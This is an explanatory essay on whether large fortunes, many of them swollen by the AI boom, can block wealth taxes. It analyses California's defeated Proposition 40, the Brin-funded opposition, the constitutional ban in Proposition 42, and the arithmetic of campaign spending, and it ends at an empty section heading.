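# Can AI Fortunes Defeat the Taxes Meant to Limit Their Power?

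## The argument that large fortunes can block their own taxation

A wealth tax is a tax on what a person owns minus what they owe. A government can charge it every year or only once, and usually exempts everyone below some threshold. People who favour such taxes want the revenue, but many also want to stop a small number of very rich people from gaining too much influence over government. That aim has drawn more attention in the 2020s, as a boom in artificial intelligence (AI) has multiplied some of the largest American fortunes. The circularity problem is the worry that anyone rich enough to threaten democratic government may also be able to defeat the tax, or weaken it after it has passed.

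### How a wealth tax differs from other taxes

Saez and Zucman, two economists who have advised American presidential campaigns on wealth taxes, analyze Senator Elizabeth Warren's 2019 plan in *Progressive Wealth Taxation* (2020). The plan would have taxed net wealth above $50 million at 2 percent a year and net wealth above $1 billion at 3 percent. A family with $100 million would have owed $1 million a year, and a family with $2 billion would have owed $49 million. California's Proposition 40, which voters rejected in November 2026, would have imposed a one-time tax of 5 percent on the net worth of the state's billionaires, payable over five years.

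An income tax applies to what comes in during a year, such as wages, interest and dividends. A rise in the value of shares normally counts as income only when the owner sells them. Until then it is an unrealised gain, and no capital gains tax is due. An estate tax applies to a whole fortune, but only once, when the owner dies.

These differences matter a great deal for company founders, who hold most of their wealth in shares they rarely sell. In *California Billionaires*, Boll, Saez and Zucman (2026) used company filings to trace the taxes of Larry Page and Sergey Brin of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. From 2019 to 2025, the four men's combined wealth grew by $723 billion, and they realised $11.8 billion in taxable gains, or 1.6 percent of the increase. In three of those seven years, Page and Brin owed no California income tax on their holdings in Alphabet, Google's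 parent company, because they sold no shares and Alphabet paid no dividends. Each man's share of Alphabet's profits over those three years was about $10 billion. Boll, Saez and Zucman estimate that unrealised gains make up at least 80 percent of the total wealth of California's billionaires.

The political case for taxing large fortunes is older than the case based on revenue and fairness. James Madison, in a 1792 essay on parties that the history site Bunk reproduces in part, wanted laws that would "reduce extreme wealth towards a state of mediocrity" without violating property rights. Zucman made the modern version of the argument in *Talking Again With Gabriel Zucman*, a conversation with fellow economist Krugman (2026). He sees a basic tension between extreme wealth and a working democracy, because the very rich can buy media companies, pay for election campaigns and fund think tanks.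 He puts billionaires' share of all political spending in the 2024 federal election cycle at 19 percent.

Limiting the power of the rich and raising revenue can require quite different taxes. Boll and his co-authors estimate that a permanent 1 percent tax on California's billionaires would raise substantial revenue. But even if the state had charged it for decades, the yearly payments alone would have left their wealth only about 15 percent lower today. That wealth grew by more than 30 percent a year in 2023, 2024 and 2025. A tax that noticeably reduced their political power would have to be much heavier, which would give billionaires much more reason to fight it. The circularity problem is therefore worse when a wealth tax is meant to limit power than when it is meant to raise revenue.

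### The premises

A journalist's version of the problem appeared a week after the California vote. Croucher (2026), in *California’s Proposition 40 fell victim to the Billionaires Paradox*, argued that the more billionaire wealth a state has, the more tempting it is to tax, and that the same wealth gives its owners the freedom to leave and the money to fight. The argument can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

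1. Large fortunes give their owners political power beyond their own votes.
2. Owners can use that power on tax law, including on a tax aimed at them.
3. Each owner has far more at stake in the tax than any one of its supporters has, and so has more reason to act.
4. Therefore a wealth tax is least likely to pass, or to last, where fortunes are largest and the case for limiting them is strongest.

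The argument concerns informal power, which comes from money, organisation or the ability to leave. Formal power, such as votes and offices, comes from the law, and a billionaire has one vote like anyone else.

The premise about stakes comes from the economist Mancur Olson, whose book *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explained why small groups with a lot to lose often beat large groups with a little to gain. Members of a large group get the benefit whether or not they help to win it, so most leave the work to others, which economists call free riding. Boll and his co-authors expected Proposition 40 to raise about $100 billion, or roughly $4,400 of public spending over five years for each of California's approximately 22.5 million families. A person with $20 billion, by contrast, would have owed $1 billion. For that person, spending $50 million on the opposing campaign makes financial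 sense if it raises the chance of defeat by more than five percentage points.

Billionaires can free ride on one another too. But when one member of a group would gain more than the whole effort costs, that member may pay for all of it, and the others benefit without paying. Economists call a group with such a member a privileged group. A few hundred billionaires, some a hundred times richer than others, fit that description well.

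Olson's logic explains who will organise and donate better than it explains how people vote, since marking a ballot takes little effort. Supporters of a tax can also have concentrated stakes. Proposition 40 reserved 90 percent of its revenue for health care, so hospitals and their staff had a much larger stake in it than the average family.

Some of these claims are easier to test than others. The difference in stakes is arithmetic. Researchers can count political spending, but the 19 percent figure does not show how many votes or laws changed because of it. The historical evidence on whether owners can turn money into tax law is at least mixed. Zucman himself points out that the United States created its progressive income tax in 1913 and its estate tax in 1916 in response to the great concentration of wealth at the time. Those two taxes refute the claim that rich opponents always win, but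 not the weaker claim that large fortunes make such taxes less likely to pass, which is the one worth testing.

The conclusion is the hardest part to check. Testing it means comparing places or periods with larger and smaller fortunes, and few governments have ever taxed wealth. It also contains a value judgement, because people who see no danger in large fortunes will not agree that the tax is "needed" anywhere.

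### Four ways to block a tax

Opponents can defeat a tax before it passes by lobbying legislators, paying for campaigns and warning that they will leave. Voting rules can make this much easier. Since 1978 California's legislature has needed a two-thirds majority in each house to raise taxes, so opponents can block an increase with a little over a third of the members of one house, and campaigners for new taxes have mostly turned to ballot initiatives. Legislators who expect an expensive fight may also never draft the bill, in which case there is no record of the defeat.

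If the tax passes, opponents can ask the courts to rule that a constitution forbids it. They can also prepare for such a challenge through entrenchment, which means writing a rule into a constitution so that an ordinary law cannot undo it. The main committee against California's billionaire tax backed Proposition 42, a measure on the same ballot that proposed a constitutional ban on new taxes on financial assets.

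Supporters have to win every time repeal comes up, because opponents can keep trying for as long as the tax exists and need only one friendly majority to succeed.

The last method is hollowing out, in which the tax stays in law but exemptions, valuation rules, trusts or weak enforcement remove most of its effect. Zucman's favourite example is France's wealth tax, which a Socialist government created in 1981. From the start it exempted stakes of more than 25 percent in a company. Most billionaires' fortunes consist of such stakes, so the tax fell mainly on people who were rich but not the richest. Most other European wealth taxes had a similar exemption for owners who helped to run their businesses.

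Saez and Zucman name three weaknesses behind the decline of the European taxes: taxpayers could move abroad or hide assets there, low thresholds caught moderately wealthy people who had little cash to pay with, and governments relied on taxpayers to report their own wealth. Political opposition may explain why nobody modernised the system, as they suggest. But the power of the rich is probably not the only cause of the decline, since homeowners with valuable houses and small pensions had a fair complaint about the taxes.

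A relocation threat is a taxpayer's warning that they will move if a tax passes, and a taxpayer can issue one without intending to go. How seriously to take the threat depends on which border the taxpayer would cross. A move from Paris to London ended a person's liability for the French tax immediately, and a Californian can escape future state taxes by settling in Nevada. A federal tax would be harder to escape by moving, because the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, and those who renounce citizenship owe income tax on all their unrealised gains, currently at 23.8 percent. Boll and his co-authors conclude that mobility is largely not a problem at the federal level. An American billionaire who wanted to avoid a federal wealth tax would have to defeat it in Congress or in court, or get the right exemptions written into it.

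### How large the AI fortunes are, and how hard to tax

On July 1, 2026, California's 250 known billionaires had about $2.3 trillion between them, equal to 52 percent of the state's yearly output. Boll and his co-authors calculate that their wealth grew by 144 percent over the three years 2023 to 2025, from $843 billion to $2,055 billion, and they attribute the surge to the AI boom. The four richest, whose companies are all deeply involved in AI, gained 322 percent. (Saez gave unpaid advice on the design of Proposition 40, but these totals rest on *Forbes* magazine's list and on public filings.)

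The 144 percent growth starts from a low base, because 2022 was a bad year for technology shares. The same paper puts the billionaires' wealth at $1,212 billion at the end of 2021. From then to the end of 2025 it grew by about 70 percent, which is still very fast for four years. Not all of the money comes from AI, since technology as a whole accounts for 73 percent of the total.

Newer fortunes have come from companies focused almost entirely on AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, was founded in 2021 and first sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026. Each of its seven co-founders kept between 237 and 241 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the next day's price, according to *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Together they held about $142 billion. All seven have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares,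 but the pledge is not legally binding. Employees' options and other share awards were worth more than $270 billion at the first day's closing price, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). Most individual employees' holdings would fall well below a billion-dollar threshold.

Founders can also give up wealth without giving up control. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for the flotation, describes a single special share that gives the founders' jointly owned company 50.1 percent of stockholder votes on most matters and has no economic rights. Under those terms, the founders could sell ordinary shares to pay a wealth tax and keep the same percentage of the votes.

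Wealth of this kind is hard to tax before a company goes public because nobody can say exactly what it is worth. A private company's shares have no daily market price. The usual substitute is the price that investors paid in the latest funding round, multiplied across the whole company, and Proposition 40 required assessors to take such rounds into account. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to $965 billion in May. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* that even the May price was only a rough guide to the founders' wealth, because the investors were buying preferred stock, which carries rights that common stock lacks. That round implied a price of $58.90 per common share. The public offering in November was priced at $83 a share. Trading opened at $111.50, but by the following afternoon the price was about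 $85, which reduced the value of a holding of 240 million shares from nearly $27 billion to a little over $20 billion.

Selling shares is difficult too. While it was still private, Anthropic (2026) warned that any sale of its shares without the board's approval was void. Most startups require board approval for transfers of common stock, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026). A founder could therefore owe tax on billions of dollars without being free to sell shares to pay it. Going public removes this obstacle only gradually. Anthropic's offering covered about 8.4 percent of the company, and agreements with existing holders release the remaining shares in stages over the following year, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). If many holders sold at once to pay a tax, the price would probably fall.

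This objection is weaker than it sounds for the largest fortunes. About 65 percent of California billionaires' wealth at the end of 2025 was in large holdings of publicly traded stock, which is easy to value and, in most cases, to sell. Each Anthropic founder sold about $280 million of shares in the offering. A 5 percent tax on $20 billion, spread over five years, comes to $200 million a year, so that sale would have covered the first instalment, before income tax on the gain. The objection is much stronger for the founder of a company that is still private, and it gives opponents a respectable reason to ask for the kind of exemption that severely weakened the European taxes.

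### Telling money from merits

A wealth tax may fail because rich opponents paid to defeat it, or because it was a bad idea that voters and legislators were right to reject. Critics have many objections that do not depend on who funds the opposition. *Wealth Taxes*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, argues that these taxes undermine growth, cause large-scale evasion and raise revenue poorly. It adds that a wealth tax would produce more cronyism. This argument is close to the circularity problem but supports the opposite conclusion, because if the rich can bend tax law, they could bend a new tax too.

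Heavy spending by either side does little to show whether money decided a vote. Opponents spend most when they think they might lose, and money can publicise a sound argument as easily as a false one. It helps to know whether opinion moved after the spending began, whether people with nothing to lose raised the same objections, and whether the same voters accepted other taxes on the rich. On the day Californians rejected the billionaire tax, they made permanent the higher income-tax rates on the top 2 percent of earners. Croucher infers that they were unwilling to bet that the richest would stay. The inference is reasonable, but it would be stronger if wealthy opponents had fought both measures equally hard.

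The two explanations are hardest to separate when voters reject a tax because they expect billionaires to relocate. If billionaires would leave, then a warning that the tax will lose revenue is correct, and a voter who heeds it is voting on the merits. But the warning is correct only because billionaires can leave, and that ability is part of the informal power that the tax's supporters complain of, so a defeat on these grounds is evidence for both explanations.

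Taxes that pass need the same scrutiny. The French tax of 1981 passed with an absolute majority behind it, and it exempted the largest shareholders' shares, so they had little reason to fight it.

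## California's Proposition 40 and the campaign against it

California's November 2026 vote is an unusually direct test of the circularity problem. Citizens there can put a tax on the ballot without the legislature's consent, and rich opponents can spend as much as they like to defeat it. Service Employees International Union–United Healthcare Workers West (SEIU-UHW) proposed the tax in October 2025, three months after Congress cut federal spending on health care. The California Budget & Policy Center, a research group that studies the state's finances, estimates that about 1.3 million Californians could lose public health insurance by 2029–30 because of the cuts.

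### What the union proposed

The tax would have applied to anyone who lived in California on January 1, 2026 and had a net worth above $1 billion. People with $1.1 billion or more would have owed 5 percent of their whole fortune, not just the part above $1 billion, according to *CA Decides*, a Hoover Institution voter guide. Between $1 billion and $1.1 billion, the rate rose from zero by 0.1 percentage points for every additional $2 million, so a person with $1.05 billion would have paid 2.5 percent, or about $26 million. Within that range, each extra dollar of wealth would have added between 50 and 60 cents in tax.

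Billionaires could pay in 2027, with their 2026 tax returns, or spread the bill over five years for an extra charge. The measure excluded many pensions and retirement accounts, as well as real estate, which a 1978 constitutional limit already protects. It also excluded physical belongings kept outside California for at least 270 days of the year. Shares and stakes in private companies counted in full, with no exemption like the French one for large shareholdings, so California's billionaires had much more reason to fight the tax than France's did.

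Liability for the tax depended on whether a person lived in California on January 1, 2026. That was ten months before the vote, so anyone who left the state during the campaign would still have owed the tax. The drafters seem to have expected a lawsuit over the date. If a court struck it down, the measure substituted the earliest date the law allowed.

Ninety percent of the money would have gone to health care, and the rest to education, food assistance and the cost of running the tax. The state could have spent at most $22.5 billion a year from the health account and $2.5 billion from the other account, and could not have used the money to replace existing state funding. The union expected the tax to raise about $100 billion in all, while the state's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst expected "tens of billions". Such estimates differ mostly because they rely on different guesses about how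 many billionaires had left or would leave.

### The governor's opposition

Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, was one of the first opponents. He tried in private negotiations to keep the tax off the ballot, according to *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax* (Hwang, 2026). In June 2026, just before the measure qualified, the union offered to settle for 2 percent. As speakers in a Hoover Institution discussion understood the offer, the union would withdraw its initiative if Newsom supported some of its other aims and backed a 2 percent tax in the legislature. A tax increase needs a two-thirds vote in each house, so it might not have passed even with Newsom's support. His office replied that the lower rate did not change his position (Fortune, 2026), and the talks failed.

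Newsom said he would support a national tax on billionaires, which they could not escape by moving to Nevada. But he argued that a tax in California alone would drive away people the state depends on for revenue, since the top 1 percent of earners pay nearly half of its personal income tax.

On November 3 voters rejected Proposition 40 by 52.8 percent to 47.2. The union's president, Dave Regan, said it would try again in 2028 if the legislature had not found another way to pay for health care.

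### Who paid for the campaign

Most of the opposition's money passed through one committee, Building a Better California, which Google's co-founder Sergey Brin and its former chief executive Eric Schmidt started in January 2026. They planned from the start for it to back candidates and other initiatives across the state as well as fight the tax, according to a person familiar with the plans cited in Bloomberg Government's *California Billionaires Unite to Beat Wealth Tax, Gain Influence* (2026). The committee later gave $6 million to a home-building measure and $1 million to a housing bond.

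Brin himself had given $66 million by early May, according to *Billionaires Pour Millions Into Ballot Fight Over California Wealth Tax* (Baron, 2026). His total was $82 million in late June and $102 million in August. In June the committee had raised a little over $118 million from fewer than a dozen donors, and more than two-thirds of it came from Brin. Most of the state's 250 or so billionaires gave nothing. This fits Olson's idea of a privileged group.

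The other donors soon gave more, though. By the end the committee had raised more than $333 million, so donors other than Brin must have given roughly $195 million after June. In one week of August it received $10 million from Chris Larsen, co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple, and $7.5 million from the venture capitalist John Doerr, according to Mission Local (2026). Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded Palantir, had already given $3 million to the political arm of the California Business Roundtable in December 2025, according to The Next Web's *Tech billionaires pour $120M into killing California’s wealth tax*.

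Three different totals for the opposition have circulated, and each counts something else:

- **$304 million** is what Building a Better California had spent by late October. It comes from Poston (2026), in *Who are the billionaires behind the $304 million effort*.
- **$333 million** is what the same committee had raised, from an Associated Press story of November 20 that appeared as ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026).
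- **$378 million** is what wealthy opponents contributed to the campaigns over three measures: against Proposition 40 and for Propositions 41 and 42, the two countermeasures. Hwang gave this figure, and Hong (2026), in *Silicon Valley’s richest outspent supporters more than 10 to one*, spells out what it covers.

The totals overlap heavily, so adding them together would count the same money twice. Brin's money went first to the committee, Building a Better California, and then to the three campaigns. The state's campaign finance regulator, the Fair Political Practices Commission or FPPC (2026), lists $158.5 million from the committee to the campaign against the tax, $59.0 million to the one for Proposition 41 and $159.2 million to the one for Proposition 42. Those gifts come to $376.7 million, more than the Associated Press says the committee had raised, most likely because the news agency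 used an earlier filing.

The familiar ratio of more than ten to one is correct if all three campaigns are counted, which puts $378 million against the union side's $33.5 million. On Proposition 40 alone, the top contributors gave $32.4 million for it and $169.8 million against it, a ratio of about one to five. Neither ratio is obviously the right one. The second leaves out the countermeasures, which were part of the effort to stop the tax and which the union had to fight out of the same $33 million. SEIU-UHW's own accounts supplied 98 percent of the money for the tax, and a single committee supplied 93 percent of the money against it.

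### What AI founders and companies did

The campaign against Proposition 40 was not an AI industry effort, although the AI boom had greatly enlarged its largest donor's fortune. OpenAI and Anthropic each gave $500,000 to support Proposition 1, a bond for veterans' and affordable housing, but neither appears on the lists of top contributors for or against Propositions 40, 41 and 42. Meta is also listed only as a supporter of the housing bond, although its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, could have owed about $10 billion in tax. The lists name only the two largest donors behind Building a Better California, so people at any of these companies could have made smaller gifts to it without being listed.

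Rogelberg reports in *Google co-founder Sergey Brin has now spent $100 million* that Brin's co-founder, Larry Page, also gave to the opposition. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, by contrast, said he intended to stay in California even if the tax passed (Bove, 2026). Several of the biggest opponents made their money in cryptocurrency or venture capital. Proposition 40 is therefore better evidence about technology fortunes in general than about the newest AI fortunes, whose owners mostly still held shares they could not freely sell.

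### Why nobody could limit the donations

American law limits how much a person may give to a candidate but not to a ballot campaign, because of a distinction the Supreme Court drew in two cases.

The first, *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), also concerned a tax on the rich. Massachusetts barred companies from spending money on ballot questions that did not materially affect their business, and its law stated that questions about taxing individuals never did. A group of banks and companies wanted to campaign against a graduated income tax. The Court struck down the ban by five votes to four, reasoning that a large gift to a candidate may buy a later favour, but a ballot measure involves no candidate who could return one. The majority suggested it might have decided differently if the state had shown that corporate money was drowning out other voices, but Massachusetts had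 offered no such evidence.

In the second case, *Citizens Against Rent Control v. City of Berkeley* (1981), the Court struck down a California city's $250 limit on contributions to ballot measure committees. Governments can still require campaigns to name their donors, which is why Brin's contributions are public.

The distinction makes sense if the only danger from political money is bribery. The circularity problem involves a different danger, that one side can pay to be heard many times more often than the other. The Court did not accept this as a reason for a limit. To cap donations in a future fight over a wealth tax, a state would have to persuade the Court to change its mind or get the federal Constitution amended.

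### When a $100 million campaign pays for itself

Brin's fortune was about $270 billion in September (Wright and Duffy, 2026, *A Google co-founder is spending $100 million to defeat California’s wealth tax*). A 5 percent tax on that would be $13.5 billion, and a $100 million donation is 0.74 percent of that bill.

If a campaign costs *C*, the tax would cost the donor *T*, and the campaign lowers the chance that the tax passes by *d*, the donor saves *d* × *T* on average. That saving exceeds the cost of the campaign whenever *d* is larger than *C* ÷ *T*. For Brin, this threshold is 0.74 percentage points, so cutting the chance of passage from 50 percent to 49 would have been enough.

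The calculation assumes that Brin would have owed the tax, but this is uncertain. Hong reports that he had relocated, and The Next Web mentions companies he moved out of California before the cutoff date. If he had stopped being a resident by January 1, he would have owed nothing. But the state's tax board considers many facts about a person's life when it decides where they live, and announcing a move or buying a house elsewhere does not settle the matter. Brin could have faced a long dispute over a very large sum. Multiplying *T* by the probability that the donor would ultimately have owed the tax accounts for this uncertainty. The same method works for the whole campaign, with the revenue from all billionaires as the amount at stake. The $30 billion in the last row is deliberately low, since even sceptical researchers at the Hoover Institution expected about $40 billion.

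| Who spends | Spending | Expected tax at stake | Fall in the chance of passage that repays it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brin, certain to owe the tax | $100 million | $13.5 billion | 0.74 points |
| Brin, with an even chance of owing it | $100 million | $6.75 billion | 1.5 points |
| Brin, with one chance in ten | $100 million | $1.35 billion | 7.4 points |
| All opponents, if the tax raises $100 billion | $378 million | $100 billion | 0.38 points |
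| All opponents, if it raises $30 billion | $378 million | $30 billion | 1.3 points |

Brin could have paid for the entire $378 million campaign himself and still come out ahead if it lowered the chance of passage by 2.8 points, provided he was liable for the tax. That is true of very few political causes. The donors therefore needed to think only that money might shift this election slightly, not that it usually decides elections.

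The table omits some factors that would lower these thresholds further. The $378 million also paid for a constitutional ban that protects the donors from later taxes, and most of the opponents presumably had political as well as financial reasons for giving. If Brin had very little chance of owing the tax, political reasons probably explain most of what he gave.

By the union's estimate, Proposition 40 would have sent up to $90 billion to health care. At that amount, a $32 million campaign for the measure would have paid for itself by raising its chance of passing by 0.04 percentage points. Spending ten times as much would still have been a bargain for patients and health workers together, but it is hard to raise that much from so many people when each can benefit without contributing.

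### Whether the money decided the vote

Polls give some idea of how many votes the money changed, which this arithmetic does not measure. In March, 52 percent of voters supported the tax and 33 percent opposed it. By August, support had fallen to 48 percent and opposition had risen to 41 percent. In November, 47.2 percent voted for it.

The tax therefore lost about 12 points of its lead between March and August and nearly 13 more between August and the election, although its opponents raised almost all their money in the second period. On August 2 the committees against Proposition 40 had reported $11.3 million in contributions, against $31.4 million for the union's committee, according to the California Secretary of State (2026). The main committee against the tax had $200,000. By mid-November it had received nearly $159 million, while the union's side had raised only about another million.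 Some of the money that Brin's committee collected before August paid for petitions to put the countermeasures on the ballot, and some may have paid for early advertising. Even so, the tax lost much of its lead before the most expensive part of the campaign began.

Support hardly moved after August. It fell by less than a point, while the vote against the tax ended almost 12 points above its August level. On balance, then, few supporters changed sides, and nearly all of the undecided voted no. (Polls have margins of error of a few points, and the totals can hide people who switched in both directions.)

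Ballot measures tend to lose support as the election approaches, even without a huge campaign against them, because voters who like the general idea learn the details and those still unsure can vote no to keep things as they are. Campaign consultants therefore usually want a measure to start well above 50 percent. At 52 percent in March, Proposition 40 was already in a weak position. The columnist Walters (2026), in *California's election featured a big showdown over taxes*, attributes the result to voters' long habit of rejecting tax increases. That habit is not very consistent, since the same electorate extended higher income taxes on top earners that day.

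On the same ballot, SEIU-UHW also backed Proposition 44, which would have required community clinics to spend 90 percent of their revenue on their programs. Voters rejected it too, although its supporters and opponents had almost equal funds, at $16.9 million and $17.5 million. Its defeat shows that the union could lose a ballot fight without facing overwhelming spending, but a single result proves little about Proposition 40, particularly because clinics are more popular than billionaires.

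#### The Democrats and unions who opposed it

Proposition 40 also had opponents who would never have owed the tax. They included Newsom, the Democratic and Republican candidates for governor, the California Teachers Association, the state's Planned Parenthood affiliates and the union council for the building trades. San Francisco's Democratic committee voted 17 to 4 against it. The state Democratic Party, the California Nurses Association, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Ro Khanna supported it.

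The state's medical association, its clinics' association and its children's hospitals all opposed the tax, even though it was meant mainly to pay for health care. By Olson's logic, they should have been among its strongest supporters. In the official voter guide, the California Secretary of State's *Imposes One-Time Tax on Certain Taxpayers*, the measure's supporters alleged that billionaires had "bought and paid for" some of the politicians and leaders who opposed it, but they offered no evidence there. Several of the groups had their own reasons to oppose it. Proposition 40 exempted its revenue from the rule that guarantees schools a share of state taxes, and the teachers' union said this would cost schools $3 billion a year. The union behind the tax was also backing a measure to control how clinics spent their money.

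The opponents' strongest objection was that a one-time tax cannot make up for a permanent cut in federal funding. The California Budget & Policy Center made the same point, even though it sees "a strong rationale" for taxing accumulated wealth. It also warned that courts might reject the residency date and that billionaires might leave. CalTax, a taxpayers' association that campaigned against the measure, complained that owners would have had little time to value assets that had never been on a market, and that anyone challenging the tax on constitutional grounds had to sue within 60 days.

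Other claims were much weaker. In the official argument against Proposition 40, opponents warned that it could lead to taxes on the savings, home equity and retirement funds of all Californians. The measure taxed only billionaires, but opponents based their warning on a clause that let the legislature amend the law without another vote of the people.

Money may have mattered mainly because it determined which of these arguments voters heard. Regan said the union would not try to compete with the billionaires on broadcast television, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. The union relied on text messages and social media instead. An undecided voter who watched television in October would have heard the case against the tax far more often than the case for it.

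The final margin was 5.6 points, so the result would have changed if 3 percent of voters had gone the other way. A campaign of this size could well have moved that many. But the measure's early lead was thin, and the governor and the teachers opposed it, so it is also quite possible that it would have lost to a campaign a quarter as large. Political scientists quoted in the Associated Press story cited both the amount of money and prominent Democrats' opposition. The evidence does not show how much each mattered, but it does rule out the idea that billionaires bought the defeat of a tax with broad support.

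### How the countermeasures worked

Opponents of a California ballot measure can campaign for a no vote and also put a rival measure on the same ballot. Under the state constitution, if voters approve two measures that conflict, the one with more yes votes prevails. A more popular rival can therefore cancel a tax that a majority has approved.

Building a Better California paid for two of these. Proposition 41 required the state auditor to examine programs funded by new taxes with a dedicated purpose, and to recommend ways of cutting each program's costs by at least 10 percent. That requirement had no obvious connection to billionaires. The important provision prohibited new taxes from exempting their revenue from the Gann limit, a cap on state spending that dates from 1979, as Proposition 40 did. If Proposition 41 won more votes than a tax on the same ballot that contained such an exemption,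 the entire tax would be void. GrowSF's *Proposition 41*, a guide from a San Francisco advocacy group that favoured the measure, defended it as closing a loophole, since a spending limit means little if every new tax can be exempted.

Proposition 42 targeted the tax more openly, banning new taxes on the ownership of financial assets and voiding any conflicting measure that received fewer votes.

Supporters of the tax had to win a majority for Proposition 40 and keep either rival from passing with more votes, so they had to teach people to vote yes on 40 and no on both rivals. Someone who wanted to tax billionaires and also protect pensions might have voted for both Propositions 40 and 42, with the second vote offsetting the first. Opponents needed only to defeat Proposition 40 or pass either rival with more votes, and they spent more on the two countermeasures than on the campaign against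 the tax. Proposition 40 failed to win a majority, so neither countermeasure was needed to block it. But Proposition 42 won about 51.6 percent, so it would probably have blocked the tax even if Proposition 40 had passed with 51 percent.

### Proposition 42 and its pension message

The ban is now Article VIII of the California constitution. Under its main clause, no state law or constitutional amendment from 2026 onward may tax people for owning or controlling "retirement holdings, individually-owned assets, and other forms of personal savings". GrowSF's *The Retirement and Personal Savings Protection Act of 2026* reproduces the full text, which defines this phrase as pensions, retirement accounts and all other personal property, including business interests, intellectual property and digital assets. Brin's Alphabet shares therefore legally count as personal savings. Existing taxes and real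 estate taxes continue as before.

A second clause bans retroactive taxes, explicitly including those that depend on where someone lived before the tax took effect. This makes a residency cutoff date like Proposition 40's unlawful. The legislature may still backdate a tax by up to a year if the governor has declared an emergency and the money goes to dealing with it. Kayla Kitson of the California Budget & Policy Center objected that governments routinely backdate ordinary taxes to the start of the year, partly so that people cannot avoid them by acting quickly.

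Critics say the ban could also apply to capital gains taxes, according to *Sergey Brin's $102 million helped sink California's billionaire tax* (Wallace, 2026). The wording gives them little support on ordinary capital gains tax, because that tax applies to a sale and the ban covers ownership. A tax on unrealised gains would be more at risk, because it would apply to people who had only owned something that rose in value, and a court could easily call that a tax on ownership.

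The campaign for the ban said little about billionaires. Its committee was called "Protect Retirement & Life Savings", and in the voter guide, the California Secretary of State's *Prohibits New State Personal Property Taxes and Certain Retroactive State Taxes*, it argued that politicians could tax workers' money once when they earned it and again while it was in a pension fund. Firefighters' and police unions supported the ban, as did Newsom. The danger to ordinary savers was remote. Lost Coast Outpost's *California Billionaires Faced Down a Tax and Won New Protections* (2026), originally a CalMatters story, reports that the only retirement accounts Proposition 40 applied to were Roth accounts, which are a type of tax-free account, holding more than $10 million. It also reports that none of the handful of bills to tax assets since 2020 had got out of a legislative committee.

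Building a Better California accounted for $159.2 million of the $159.4 million that the FPPC lists in support of Proposition 42. The police unions' committee gave $150,000. Opponents had about $33 million, nearly all of it the union money that was also meant to win the vote on Proposition 40.

Still, the ban barely passed. Its share of the vote fell from 54 percent in early returns to 51.6 percent on November 9, when counting was nearly over. Slightly more people voted against the billionaire tax than voted to ban such taxes in future, so some Californians must have opposed this tax without wanting to rule out future ones. John Laird, a Democrat who chairs the state senate's budget committee, said he had never imagined that Proposition 42 would pass on its own.

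The ban's success is the strongest evidence in California for the circularity problem. In *The Populist Paradox* (1999), the political scientist Elisabeth Gerber studied ballot measures in several states and found that wealthy interest groups were good at blocking measures but had great difficulty passing new ones. The campaign fit this pattern when it stopped Proposition 40, but departed from it by also winning new constitutional protection for its donors. Voters who backed the ban may have sincerely wanted it, and the pension argument was at least accurate about what the text covers, but the measure would not have been on the ballot without the donors.

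### What it would take to reverse the ban

Only voters can repeal Proposition 42, by approving another constitutional amendment with a simple majority. Supporters of repeal can put one on the ballot by collecting signatures, or the legislature can do so with a two-thirds vote in each house. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the California Labor Federation, said the ban was "not set in stone".

Legally, the union has lost less than it might seem. The constitution already limited any tax on shares to 0.4 percent of their value, so a 5 percent tax would have required a constitutional amendment approved by a majority of voters. A single new measure could repeal Article VIII and create the tax. Legislators can no longer impose a small annual tax on financial assets, but they had shown no interest in doing so.

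The political damage is probably greater. The next campaign for a wealth tax will have to ask voters to remove a provision they know as protection for their pensions, and opponents will certainly say so. It will also face an existing organisation, Building a Better California, which has plans beyond this fight, according to *Billionaire Sergey Brin is building political infrastructure that will last* (Hong, 2026). The voters may be less favourable too. Wesley Hussey, a political scientist at California State University, Sacramento, told the Associated Press that he did not expect "such a good Democratic electorate in the near future".

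Entrenchment of this kind is much stronger in Texas. Voters there banned taxes on individuals' net worth in 2023. In November 2025 they also banned estate and inheritance taxes, certain taxes on trading securities, and taxes on capital gains, including unrealised ones. All these bans passed by wider margins than Proposition 42, though Texas had no billionaire tax on the ballot and no prospect of passing one. Texas is far more conservative than California, but its votes suggest that a ban on taxing assets may not need $159 million behind it to win.

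Texas has no citizens' initiative. Its legislature put the bans on the ballot, and a repeal can get there only by a two-thirds vote in both houses. Even if a majority of Texans wanted to tax large fortunes, they could not vote on it while more than a third of either house was opposed. In California, a simple majority of voters can repeal a measure that passed by a simple majority.

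## Billionaires leaving California and the dispute over revenue

Proposition 40 set a residency cutoff date of January 1, 2026, so that moving away during the campaign would not avoid the tax. The amount due depended on net worth on December 31, 2026, so a billionaire who moved to Florida in February would have owed tax even on gains made there.

A study that Boll and colleagues cite allows a rough estimate of how much the cutoff mattered. The economists Enrico Moretti and Daniel Wilson found that a state estate tax reduces the number of the 400 richest Americans who die in that state by 35 percent. Billionaires pay such taxes at an average rate of about 8.25 percent. If the response shrinks in proportion to the rate, a state that announced a 5 percent tax well in advance would lose about 21 percent of the wealth it hoped to tax.

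The January 1, 2026 cutoff still gave billionaires a short time to leave California. The union filed its first version of the proposal 77 days before that date, and the final text appeared on November 26, 2025, five weeks before it. An owner with $10 billion could save $500 million by leaving by December 31. An earlier cutoff would have prevented this, but it would probably have been harder to defend in court.

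### Who moved, and what they moved

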